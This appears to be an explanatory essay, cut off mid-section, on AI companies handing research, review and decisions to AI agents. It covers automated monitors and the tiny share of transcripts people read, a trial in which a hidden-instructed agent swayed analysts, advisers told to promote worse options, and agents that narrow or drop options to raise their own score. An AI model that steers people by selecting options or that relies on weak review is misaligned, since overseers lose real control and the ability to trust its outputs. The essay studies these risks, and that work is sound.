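Pistillo and colleagues work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior, and wrote their report to persuade policymakers to act. They use the word "handoff" for the transfer of work, review and decisions to AI agents. AI companies have handed over more of the work than of the review or the decisions. As of November 2026, Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Anthropic had put the figure above 80% in May, and in the low single digits for the period before it released its coding agent in February 2025.

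The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of how much faster research goes. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, a figure the company calls "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. When it surveyed 130 of its research staff in March, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic suspects this is also too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

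By November 2026, OpenAI's research organization used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday, according to Pistillo and colleagues. This figure counts the time agents spend working, so an agent that spends a day on a dead end adds a full workday. OpenAI also reports how often agents succeed at each type of research task, which is a better guide to what people still have to do. By Amdahl's law, the tasks where agents fail will take up a growing share of the total time as agents speed up the rest, and the company will have the most to gain from automating those tasks next.

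AI companies have removed people from the review of agents' activity to nearly the same extent. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. People read about 50 transcripts a week. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that people review at most 0.0001% of agent activity, or one transcript in a million. They calculate a share of 0.001% to 0.01% for OpenAI's internal coding agents.

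These percentages cover only dedicated safety review. They leave out engineers who read Claude's programs to see whether they work, so people see far more of what agents do than one transcript in a million. The Anthropic figures also cover only its most-used internal platform. Reviewing a tiny share can be enough if the monitors select the right cases, much as a bank can look for fraud without having staff read every payment. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's figures, says that a separate system also checks actions before agents carry them out. In August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions.

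The 50 transcripts that safety reviewers read each week show how heavily the company relies on its monitors, but not how much the monitors miss, which depends partly on why reviewers overlook errors. If the number of agents doubled and the reviewers still read 50 transcripts a week, the share of transcripts they read would halve, even if no one decided to reduce human review.

Anthropic also uses AI in routine code review. An automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they go into the codebase. When the company tested it on the bugs behind past failures of its public website, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of them. Engineers had missed all of these bugs, so the reviewer clearly adds something. But because the test included only bugs that people had missed, it did not measure how often Claude would miss bugs that people catch.

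### What it means that Claude "leads" 26% of the research

Anthropic estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February 2026. The estimate uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it is fully autonomous. At AL3 ("AI collaborates"), agents do large pieces of a task under close direction, while people make the decisions and combine the pieces. At AL4 ("AI leads"), agents complete most of a task from a high-level request, while people supervise, correct the course and approve the result.

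Suppose a training run slows down after its first week and an engineer asks Claude for help. Claude is collaborating if she tells it which logs to compare and which settings to test. It is leading if she asks it to find out why the run slowed down, and it chooses the tests and brings back an answer for her to approve. She picked the problem in both cases. In August, Anthropic rated more than 90% of its work at the level of collaboration or above, and none of the work it measured at full autonomy.

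According to IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, chat messages and documents of July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how the tasks had been done, and a separate Claude model graded how automated they were. Claude had also done much of the work being graded. The grades may still be right, but a misunderstanding shared by both models could affect every category at once. The records can also make Claude's part look larger than it was. If two researchers decide on an experiment over lunch and one then types a short request to Claude, the records include the request but not the discussion.

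The 26% is easy to misread as a share of direction-setting. Pistillo and colleagues make this mistake in their summary when they infer from the figure that AI agents are increasingly taking over "safety assessments and deployment decisions". Later in the report, they describe decisions as the function that companies have handed over least. People still set the higher-level directions, and chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees still authorize the consequential steps. Anthropic is considering requiring people to approve certain decisions, but it has not said which.

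The figure does show that agents make many of the smaller decisions between a request and its result. Pistillo and colleagues point out that how much this matters depends on how the 26% is distributed. Claude could lead about a quarter of the tasks in every project, with people deciding what happens in between. Or it could lead every task in a quarter of the projects, which would then run with almost no human involvement. The total is the same in both cases, which is one reason for proposals to make more detailed reporting standard.

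Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, relays an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. This may be right, but it rests on a short record and assumes that the remaining tasks will be as easy to hand over as the first quarter of tasks, although a company would normally begin with the easiest. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds that the numbers would probably shift if companies agreed to slow down together.

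### An outside look at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has made the most extensive independent check of such claims. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but paid it nothing.

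METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says the 1.4 may be lower because earlier scores for Anthropic's models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

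METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled, for example, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident in ruling out faster growth in computing as the explanation, though it thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025.

A doubling is modest compared with the other figures. If AI did its share of the work 20 times as fast as people, then by Amdahl's formula the whole process would run twice as fast once AI had taken over only 53% of it. The comparison is rough, because METR measured how fast models improve, not how long projects take, and staff already used some AI in the earlier period. Still, it shows that a company can have AI write nine tenths of its code while people still do about half of the work that limits its pace. METR also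 found that the acceleration came mainly from AI assisting researchers. According to Globaia's summary, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life".

METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. The central question here is whether human decisions are becoming such a bottleneck. Outsiders cannot check this because, as Mowshowitz reports, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose the redactions, so readers know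 they must trust its estimate without seeing most of that evidence.

### Tests of research judgment

To set direction, agents need judgment about which experiments to run and what the results mean. In Anthropic's next-step test, Claude's win rate against researchers rose from 51% to 64%, but the test's design supports a narrower conclusion than that agents already have this judgment.

Anthropic selected 129 moments from real working sessions, held from January to March 2026, in which researchers used Claude on open-ended problems such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. At each moment, the researcher had taken a detour that set the work back. Various Claude models proposed a next step with access only to what had happened up to that point. A separate Claude model, which had access to the session's outcome, judged whether the proposal or the researcher's choice was better. Claude's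 win rate rose by the equivalent of about 17 wins in 129 cases.

So the test covered only moments when the researchers had chosen badly. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and the models' proposals won only about 20% of the time. As a rough estimate, if every moment were either a detour or a strong move, letting a model with these win rates choose would beat the researcher more than half the time only if over two thirds of the moments were detours. Few researchers choose badly that often, but a model that does well at detours could still be valuable as a second opinion, provided somebody notices when to ask for one.

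A second project gave agents much more freedom. They studied whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Methods were scored by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. Agents based on Claude closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, with computing that cost about $18,000.

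The agents proposed every hypothesis and designed every experiment, which is strong evidence that they can carry out research once they have a goal. They also worked about ten times as many hours as two people work in a week. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. A numerical score with a known maximum is a target that suits AI, for the same reasons that drew materials research toward crystal structures whose stability a computer could predict.

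*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a set of eight tasks in AI research, separates judgment from programming skill. A person or a model acted as the "researcher", proposing experiments and interpreting the results, while the same coding agent always ran the experiments. Each researcher could use up to 40 hours on one advanced AI chip. The 24 human experts had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They were paid to study the relevant literature first, but they could not use AI to design experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and only the best attempt counted.

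Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing time experts and AI models needed to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, averaged 2.3, and its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model could be barely or far ahead of the experts. The multiplier of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before.

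In the same runs, the quality of a model's final result, regardless of speed, doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no such acceleration. Recent models have therefore become much faster at matching an expert's result, while their ability to surpass it has improved at the old rate. The tasks also favor fast trial and error, because Jaffe and Sherburn designed them to give quick feedback and be easy to score.

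All three tests depend on how one defines a good choice, and a model can appear to have a preference when it has none. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tests research and engineering judgment with 502 two-choice questions. The paper notes that swapping the two options changes many models' answers, so it counts an answer as correct only if the model gives it in both orders.

### Will people keep choosing the problems?

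None of these tests requires a model to choose the problem. Jaffe and Sherburn include "the ability to pick interesting problems" in their definition of research taste, but measure only the other two parts, designing experiments and interpreting results. These tests therefore provide no evidence for or against the view that people will continue to choose the problems.

The best reason to expect people to keep choosing research problems is that a model gets little feedback to learn from. An experiment in *TasteVal* returns a score within hours, but it may take ten years to learn whether a research problem was a good choice, and nobody finds out what the rejected problems would have led to. Past successes are a poor substitute for that feedback. For example, the "la Caixa" Foundation's screening models rejected an unusual proposal that the ordinary selection process went on to fund. Anthropic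 still sees large gaps in Claude's ability to choose goals, and says it is "genuinely unclear" whether current training methods can close them.

Anthropic nevertheless leans toward the view that taste may be another skill AI will acquire in time, as it did explaining jokes. It also argues that progress in AI seldom depends on a brilliant choice of problem, because researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which AI already does well. The comparison with jokes is weak evidence, since it picks a skill that models did acquire. The second argument is stronger, because agents that take the routine steps could shape much of the result without having good taste.

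"Choosing problems" also includes both predicting which line of work will succeed and deciding which goals are worth pursuing. Models may well learn to make such predictions as companies collect records of thousands of agent-run projects. But better prediction cannot settle, for example, whether a laboratory should use its computing to develop cheaper models or safer ones, because the people affected want different things. An organization can still give an AI the authority to decide, but no test score would show that the AI was entitled to it.

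People can also keep choosing the problems but have less and less time for each one. Anthropic expects that if Claude never develops good research taste, researchers will spend most of their time on direction, each steering far more work than before. Someone who goes from directing one project to directing twenty still chooses the problems, but can give each project only a twentieth of the attention. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

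An organization also doesn't have to wait until AI chooses as well as people do before handing decisions over to it. A researcher who picks one experiment a day and is right half the time gets a useful result every two days. Agents that pick ten a day and are right one time in five get two useful results every day. The agents use five experiments for each success and the researcher uses two, so the researcher's better judgment is an advantage only when experiments are expensive. On that reasoning, a company would let agents choose experiments that need little computing well before their judgment matched a person's, and would keep people longest on the choices that need the most.

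## How the one who proposes the options shapes the decision

Suppose a laboratory follows that reasoning and keeps a researcher in charge of its one expensive experiment each month. Agents run hundreds of small tests and bring her three candidates for that experiment. She has the final say, since she can pick any of them or refuse them all. But she never sees the candidates that the agents dropped, and if she refuses all three, the chips sit idle for a month.

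Long before there were AI agents, economists and political scientists studied people who have the final say on options that someone else proposes, mostly in referendums, legislatures and firms. Their models can be used to work out how much that final say is worth.

### What a veto is worth

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal considered a public agency that wants a large budget and proposes a single figure to voters, who can accept it or keep the status quo. A simplified version has one approver instead of many voters and places every possible budget on a line. The status quo is 0, the approver's ideal is 4, and the proposer's ideal is 10. Each prefers whichever budget is closer to their own ideal.

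The approver rejects any proposal farther from her ideal of 4 than the status quo of 0. Since 8 is as far from 4 as 0 is, she accepts any proposal from 0 to 8, assuming she accepts a tie. The proposer, whose ideal is 10, knows this and proposes 8. The outcome is now 2 away from his ideal instead of 10, while the approver is no closer to hers than before, even though she has an absolute veto.

The proposer can get more when the status quo is worse for the approver. If her ideal is *a* and the status quo is a lower number *q*, the highest proposal she accepts is 2*a* − *q*.

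| Status quo | Highest proposal she accepts | Her distance from her ideal afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 0 | 8 | 4 |
| −2 | 10 | 6 |

If the researcher rejects all three candidates, the result is an idle month. The faster the agents work, the more she gives up by refusing, so she will accept proposals that are further from what she wanted.

In theory, a right to amend removes the proposer's advantage, because the approver can change the proposal to 4. But working out an amendment takes effort. If she minds that effort as much as a distance of 1 on the line, the proposer can offer 5 and she will accept it unchanged. If she minds it as much as a distance of 4 or more, he can offer 8 as before. An approver who would have to redo weeks of agents' analysis to build an alternative is close to the second case.

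She could also invite a second proposer, but how much this helps depends on what the second proposer wants. A rival whose ideal is 1 can beat an offer of 8, because 1 is closer to 4. The first proposer then has to lower his offer and the rival has to raise his, so both move toward 4. A rival whose ideal is 6 simply offers 6, and the first proposer has no reason to undercut an offer that is already lower than he likes. A rival with the same leanings as the first proposer, such as one whose ideal is 9, gives her no protection, because both are content with 8.

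### When the proposer knows more

Romer and Rosenthal's approver knows exactly what each option is worth to her. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole dropped that assumption in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). They separated formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what an organization decides. Their model has a principal, such as a research director, who holds the formal authority, and a subordinate, whom economists call the agent. Some of the possible projects are so bad that neither would choose a project without information about it.

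The director finds out what the projects are worth with probability E, and the agent does with probability e. If the director is informed, she picks her own favorite. If only the agent is informed, he recommends his favorite and she approves it, because on average it is better for her than doing nothing. If neither is informed, they do nothing. The agent's choice therefore prevails with probability (1 − E)e. With E = 0.1 and e = 0.95, that is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. The director picks her own favorite in 10% of cases, and nothing happens in the remaining 4.5%.

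She may be quite happy with this. If the agent's favorite project also suits her 70% of the time, approving his proposals gets her a good project in about 60% of all cases, in addition to the 10% in which she finds one herself. If she rejected every proposal she could not judge, she would have only that 10%. Aghion and Tirole's model thus explains why a sensible person would hand over real authority and keep doing so.

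It also explains why the agent's choice prevails more often when one person directs more work. Suppose a researcher with a single project has a 50% chance of being informed about it. The agent's choice then prevails with probability 0.5 × 0.95, or 47.5%. If she directs twenty projects and her chance of being informed about each falls proportionally to 2.5%, the agent's share rises to about 93%. Improving the agent has a much smaller effect. When the researcher's chance of being informed (E) is 0.1, a perfectly informed agent would prevail in 90% of cases instead of 85.5%.

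Aghion and Tirole argue that human subordinates who expect to be overruled put less effort into finding good projects, so a director may gain by not checking their work too closely. AI agents don't lose motivation when they are overruled. An organization that replaces subordinates with AI agents therefore loses one of its better reasons for keeping the director uninformed, though her limited time remains another.

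### When the order of votes picks the winner

When several people decide together, whoever arranges the votes can influence the outcome without withholding any option or knowing more than the others. For example, a hospital, a patients' association and a regulator might have to agree on what a new AI research program should study first.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
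| Hospital | Common scans | Rare diseases | Drug safety |
| Patients' association | Rare diseases | Drug safety | Common scans |
| Regulator | Drug safety | Common scans | Rare diseases |

Two of the three prefer scans to rare diseases, two prefer rare diseases to drug safety, and two prefer drug safety to scans. Because these majority preferences are circular, whichever option the chair holds back for the second vote wins. If the first vote is between scans and rare diseases, scans win and then lose to drug safety. If it is between rare diseases and drug safety, rare diseases win and then lose to scans.

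Voters who see this coming can change the result, but the order chosen by the chair still determines the winner. In the first of those two orders, if scans won the first round, they would lose to drug safety in the second. The hospital prefers rare diseases to drug safety, so it votes for rare diseases in the first round, and rare diseases win both votes.

Such circles do not arise when the options lie on a line, as budgets do, and everyone prefers options closer to their own ideal. The middle voter's ideal then beats every alternative, so the order of voting does not matter. Research priorities can seldom be arranged on a single line.

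### Selection power in AI agents

An AI agent can be the proposer, the better-informed subordinate and the chair at once. In *Towards Selection as Power*, De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026) call the resulting influence "selection power". They work at the bank Santander's AI laboratory and focus on regulated business where decisions are hard to reverse.

Their definition starts from Y, the set of all options the rules allow. The agent uses its internal state and the current situation to produce a smaller set S, which the person sees, and a rationale for the options in S. The agent has selection power if it alone controls this step. It can then leave out allowable options, rank some above others, or word the rationales so that one option looks better. In Romer and Rosenthal's example, Y might run from 0 to 10, while S contains only 8.

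Checks on the final choice can therefore miss the problem. Say a bank's agent recommends three investment funds to a client, all of them legal and suitable, but always leaves out the cheapest. An auditor who examines the three funds finds nothing wrong. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz call this "cosmetic alignment", in which every option shown follows the rules but the outcomes drift away from what the institution intended. The agent in their analysis drops options because they would lower its own score. That was not why the screening models at the "la Caixa" Foundation flagged an unusual proposal for removal, so unfamiliarity alone can cause the same drift.

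Kops and Tsakas (2026) prove in *Choice via AI* that every recommendation an AI makes can match a person's preferences even when the AI's own preferences differ, so a good record of past advice gives limited reassurance. They model an adviser that may misread a menu of options before it recommends the best of what it has understood. Suppose a funder prefers laboratory work to data analysis, and data analysis to fieldwork. An AI that overlooks fieldwork altogether could recommend the funder's favorite from every menu of two or three of these options, even if it would rank fieldwork first once it noticed it.

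### A trial with hidden coin flips

None of these models shows how often people go along with an AI agent. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), the usual assumption is that experts hand over the code and calculations but still make the decisions that matter. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in a randomized trial, *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, which Anthropic published in October 2026.

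Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect, worked with the coding agent Claude Code on data from a made-up farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidized an advisory service that about 40% of its members had joined. Its board wanted to extend the service if it raised productivity by roughly 3 to 4% and otherwise end it, but had not said what it meant by productivity.

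Each analyst had to settle this and three other questions, and could defend either answer to each. If the advice led farmers to harvest 5% more per hectare but also to spend 4% more, yield per hectare would clear the board's threshold, but yield per dollar of operating cost would rise by only 1%. According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report with a sensational headline but detailed figures, each choice could shift the estimate by several percentage points.

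For each analyst and each question, a virtual coin flip that the analysts did not know about determined which answer the agent would favor. The agent had hidden instructions to bring up this answer and make the best honest case for it. It was not allowed to lie, invent data or hide unwelcome results, and it could change its position if the evidence clearly contradicted it.

| Question | One answer | The other answer | Analysts who went with the agent |
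|---|---|---|---|
| What is productivity? | Yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How much does each farm count? | All equally | In proportion to production | 90% |
| How should one compare farms? | By their change after joining, relative to farms that did not join | By their levels, adjusted for other differences | 82% |
| Which farms should the estimate cover? | Those that joined | All members | 81% |

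Overall, the analysts chose the option the agent favored 86% of the time. They would have done so half the time if the agent had had no influence, so its effect is smaller than 86% suggests but still very large. In roughly 72 of every 100 decisions, the analyst did whatever the agent favored. In the other 28, she would have made the same choice regardless, and the coin matched that choice in half of them, which brings the total to 86. The 95% confidence interval for the 72 is 60 to 83.

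Many of the analysts probably had no opinion to begin with. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the agent gave its view first on 77% of the decisions, and that on 39% the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Such analysts are like the uninformed director in Aghion and Tirole's model, who approves what her subordinate proposes.

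In 38 cases, an analyst had stated a preference before the agent did. When the agent then argued for the other answer, the analyst switched 60% of the time, compared with 6% when the agent agreed. One analyst had spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan. The agent objected to two of its main choices, and the analyst accepted the recommendation in a short note. Aghion and Tirole's model does not allow for this, because in it an informed director simply overrules the subordinate, whereas here the agent, as subordinate, changed the mind of the analyst, as director.

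### From the small choices to the recommendation

The agent also had a randomly assigned preference about the final recommendation. When it favored extending the service, 54% of the analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it favored ending it. Herdagdelen and colleagues put the difference at 17 points, with a p-value of 0.069. This means that if the agent had no influence, a gap at least this large would still appear in about 7% of such trials, which is above the usual 5% threshold. The evidence that the agent could get analysts to recommend a policy at odds with their own figures is weaker still, with an estimated effect of 23 points and a p-value of 0.110. With only 50 analysts, the trial could easily have missed a real effect of moderate size.

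One explanation is that by this stage there was little left to decide. Once an analyst had an estimate, she mostly had to check whether it cleared the board's threshold. The estimate depended on the four earlier choices, and so reflected the coin flips. Herdagdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service from the four coin flips alone, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common recommendation. They had not planned this analysis in advance and the sample was small, so the exact figure may not hold up, but the mechanism is arithmetic and does not depend on it.

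In the trial, the choices about how to measure and compare did much to determine what the board would hear. This makes a finding from a separate Anthropic study less reassuring. Anthropic found that when people use its coding tool, they decide what to build and the agent decides how.

### What the analysts said afterward

After the task, the analysts answered written questions about why they had chosen one option over the other, without access to their conversations with the agent. They remembered most of their decisions correctly. When explaining them, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Slightly more than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. Those who had followed the agent on all four questions were about as confident as the rest, averaging 71 out of 100 compared with 73.

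The 15% figure shows that a written justification is a poor guide to where a decision came from, but it does not prove that the analysts were unaware of the agent's part or wanted to hide it. Someone who is asked why she measured yield per hectare will normally give a reason, and may not think to add who suggested it.

People overlook influences on their judgment even when no AI is involved. In an experiment that The Transmitter describes, researchers gave real estate agents listings with altered prices. The prices swayed the professionals as much as they swayed undergraduates. The students admitted this, but the professionals mostly insisted they had relied on the property and the neighborhood. In Anthropic's trial, research experience also made no reliable difference to how far the analysts followed the AI agent, and neither did education, self-rated expertise or trust in AI, according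 to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026).

### How far the result carries over

The main limitation is that the researchers told the agent to take a side. The trial therefore measures what a one-sided agent can do, not how often agents are one-sided in ordinary use. They may often be, since the agent picked the same five options in 91% of runs when Herdagdelen and colleagues gave it no preference. Without instruction, though, it might argue for those options less insistently.

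The analysts knew the methods but not the subject, and nearly a third had at most two years of professional experience. An agricultural economist who had spent years debating yield measures would probably have been harder to influence. The farms were also fictional and the data synthetic, so nobody would lose anything if the board made the wrong decision. However, analysts often work on unfamiliar subjects for clients they will not meet again. The trial covered one task and one model, Claude Opus 4.8.

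KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun. Registering a plan is meant to stop researchers from looking at the data and then choosing the analysis that gives the best result. The late registration matters for the borderline findings about the final recommendation, but hardly for the main result, since the coin flips were random and no reasonable choice of method would erase a 72-point effect.

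### Work with and without the agent

The analysts who used the agent seem to have done better work than the 11 others from the same pool who chose to do the task without AI. Graders who did not know which analysts had used AI found serious errors of method or code in 3 of the 50 analyses produced with the agent and in 6 of the 11 produced without it. The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 minutes without it.

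The coin flip determined what the agent favored, but people chose for themselves whether to use it. Those who declined may have been less skilled, less careful or less used to modern tools. There were only eleven of them, so each error moves their error rate by 9 points. Still, the gap between 55% and 6% is wide, and anyone who takes agents away from analysts to keep them independent should expect more mistakes.

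Delegating more doesn't always reduce mistakes. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals used the same agent on a data science test that a large company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into pieces and checked the agent's output, and so finished less. Expertise seems to have helped in this study but not in Anthropic's, possibly because the decisions were of different kinds. An expert can find the flaw in an invalid solution by checking it, but there is no such flaw to find when choosing between two sound measures of productivity.

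### Is it a mistake to follow a good argument?

One could argue that the analysts did nothing wrong. The options were defensible by design, the agent's arguments were honest, and people ought to be moved by good arguments. A junior analyst who took the same advice from a senior colleague would seem sensible. On this view, if two answers are equally good, it matters little that an agent swayed the choice between them.

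This defense is incomplete because a coin flip decided which answer the agent argued for. An analyst who weighed both sides would have reached the same answer either way, but most of these analysts would have signed the opposite answer if the coin had landed differently. Judging by their confidence scores, they would probably have felt just as sure of it. Their reasons were good, but they had heard the reasons for only one side. The agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose differently, and the analysts often did not ask.

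The cooperative's board hired the analyst to exercise judgment, and the analyst's signature seemed to show that this had happened. On most questions, however, the board got the result of a coin flip with a well-written justification. The board might have been satisfied with either measure of productivity, but whether farms should produce more per hectare or more per dollar depends on what the cooperative is for. That made it a question for the board rather than for the agent or the analyst, and a report with a single estimate would give the board no reason to think there had been a choice.

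Following the agent is also only as safe as the agent's preferences. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarizes an experiment with 233 people in which some AI advisers had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option. These advisers shifted people's preferences toward it by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions, and more than three quarters of the people they misled still called them helpful. This failure differs from the one in Anthropic's trial because the promoted options were in fact worse. But the person receiving the advice may not be able to tell an adviser with an arbitrary preference from one with a harmful purpose.

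### When every team uses the same model

An arbitrary preference does little harm if each adviser has a different one. If twenty teams study the same question and choose freely between two equally good methods, about ten will use each, and anyone who reads their reports will notice if the conclusions depend on the method. If all twenty use the same model, with the same default, and it influences them as much as it did in the trial, about 17 will use the method it favors. If each team chose by tossing a coin, 17 or more would pick that method only about once in 800 tries, so a reader who took the teams to be independent would mistake their agreement for strong evidence that the method is better.

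Herdagdelen and colleagues warn of such a false consensus. According to IT之家, they extend the warning to AI safety research, where a model could influence the people checking whether models like it are safe. The size of the effect outside the trial is uncertain, because an agent without instructions may push less hard and teams phrase their requests differently. Shared defaults are also not necessarily bad. Scientific fields had shared habits long before AI, and a shared default can spread a better method faster than a textbook can.

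Twenty teams with their own habits make different errors, and their disagreements are often the first sign that something depends on an assumption. Teams that share a model can lose this sign, and with it the chance to notice a mistake, even when every team has a qualified person in charge who could have chosen otherwise. Buying models from different companies helps only if the models' preferences differ. Tang and Yang's agents often proposed overlapping research ideas even when different models ran them, as in the case of the second proposer whose ideal is 9.

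### Asking first, arguing both sides and showing the alternatives

The simplest remedy is for the agent to ask for the person's view before giving its own. The trial partly tested this, because in 38 cases the analyst had already taken a side. In those cases, the agent's preference still moved the choice by 53 points, compared with 72 over all decisions. If asking first had the same effect, it would reduce the agent's influence by about a quarter. The true figure could be higher or lower, given so few cases. Analysts who volunteer an opinion may also hold it more firmly than those who are asked for one.

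Writing the view down also leaves a record, so an organization can count how often people change their minds after hearing from the agent, and in which direction. KIberblick suggests that teams also note which alternatives the agent proposed and which ones a person examined. It is worth knowing if nobody ever departs from the agent's suggestions, although this could mean that the suggestions are good.

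Herdagdelen and colleagues also propose that agents make the strongest case for each option. This addresses the trial's most obvious problem, that analysts heard only one side, but no agent in the trial argued both sides, so the results don't show how much a second argument would help. An agent with a preference could still argue one side better than the other. It would also choose which two options to argue for, and a person who hears two good cases may think there are no other options.

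Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, recommends that analysts write standing instructions telling the agent to state each choice and explain why a competent person might choose differently. He wants to know, before signing an analysis, how its conclusions would change under the alternatives. Four questions with two answers each give 16 possible analyses, and an agent that has written the code for one can run the others in little extra time. If nine of the 16 cleared the board's threshold and seven did not, and most of the nine used yield per hectare, the board would learn that the recommendation depended on how it defined productivity. The board could then specify which definition it intended.

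Running every combination works for choices that somebody has identified. In the trial, the researchers knew where to look because they had built the four questions into the task. In ordinary work, an agent makes dozens of small choices, such as which records to discard or how to treat a missing value, and has to judge which are worth raising. If an analyst lists the choices she expects before the agent starts, she will catch some that it would not have raised. This takes time, and she is more likely to manage it in a field she knows well.

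## What human review catches and what it misses

In the farming trial, both answers to each question were defensible, so nobody could have shown that the analysts were wrong. Many other decisions can be wrong. For example, a family either qualifies for a benefit under the rules or does not, so an agency can count how many wrong decisions its reviewers stop.

### Four steps between an error and its correction

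Suppose a benefits agency uses an AI system to make 100,000 decisions a week, of which 1,000 are wrong. An automated monitor checks most of the decisions and flags suspicious ones, and staff read some of the flags. The agency corrects an error only if the monitor covers the decision and flags it, and a person then reads the flag and acts on it. The chance of all this happening is

P(caught) = m × f × r × a

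Here m is the share of wrong decisions that the monitor covers, f is the share of covered wrong decisions that it flags, r is the share of flags that a person reads, and a is the share of read flags on which the person acts. With values of 0.95, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.6, their product is 0.0456, so the agency corrects about 46 of its 1,000 wrong decisions, even though three of the four shares are above one half.

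| Step | Success rate now | Errors caught per 1,000 if this step never failed |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor covers the decision | 95% | 48 |
| Monitor flags it | 80% | 57 |
| A person reads the flag | 10% | 456 |
| The person acts | 60% | 76 |

A flawless monitor would catch every error among the decisions it covers, but the agency would correct only 11 more errors a week. Reading is the weakest step, and making it perfect would multiply the number of errors corrected each week by ten.

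Hiring ten times as many reviewers may be unaffordable, but the agency can change which flags its staff read first. Suppose 5,000 flags arrive each week, 760 of them concern real errors, and staff have time for 500. If they pick flags at random, they will see about 76 real errors and correct about 46 of them. If the monitor can rank the flags well enough to put 380 real errors in the top 500, the same staff will correct 228 at the same rate.

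The formula works only if the agency measures each share on cases that got through the earlier steps. Reviewers would catch a larger share of mistakes in a training exercise full of obvious ones than among the flags they actually receive, so using the exercise's results would make the total too high.

### When flags arrive faster than people can read them

A more sensitive monitor can make review worse. Suppose the agency lowers the threshold for a flag, so that the monitor flags 90% of the errors it covers, up from 80%, but the weekly number of flags doubles to 10,000. Staff still read only 500 of them, or 5%, so the agency corrects only 26 errors a week. Reading twice as fast does not help if reviewers then recognize errors half as often.

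Unread flags also pile up. If 5,000 arrive each week and reviewers read 500, the backlog reaches 18,000 after four weeks. A flag at the back of the line would then wait another 36 weeks, and a family may go without money for most of a year before anyone reads its flag.

Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to report how long each stage of review takes. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run, so a faster monitor would have made little difference. A sudden surge of flags could also overwhelm reviewers. Anthropic's staff review about 50 transcripts a week, and Pistillo and colleagues calculate that 5,000 flags from one incident would take years to clear at that rate, although they accept that a company could work faster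 in an emergency.

### Why reviewers let errors through

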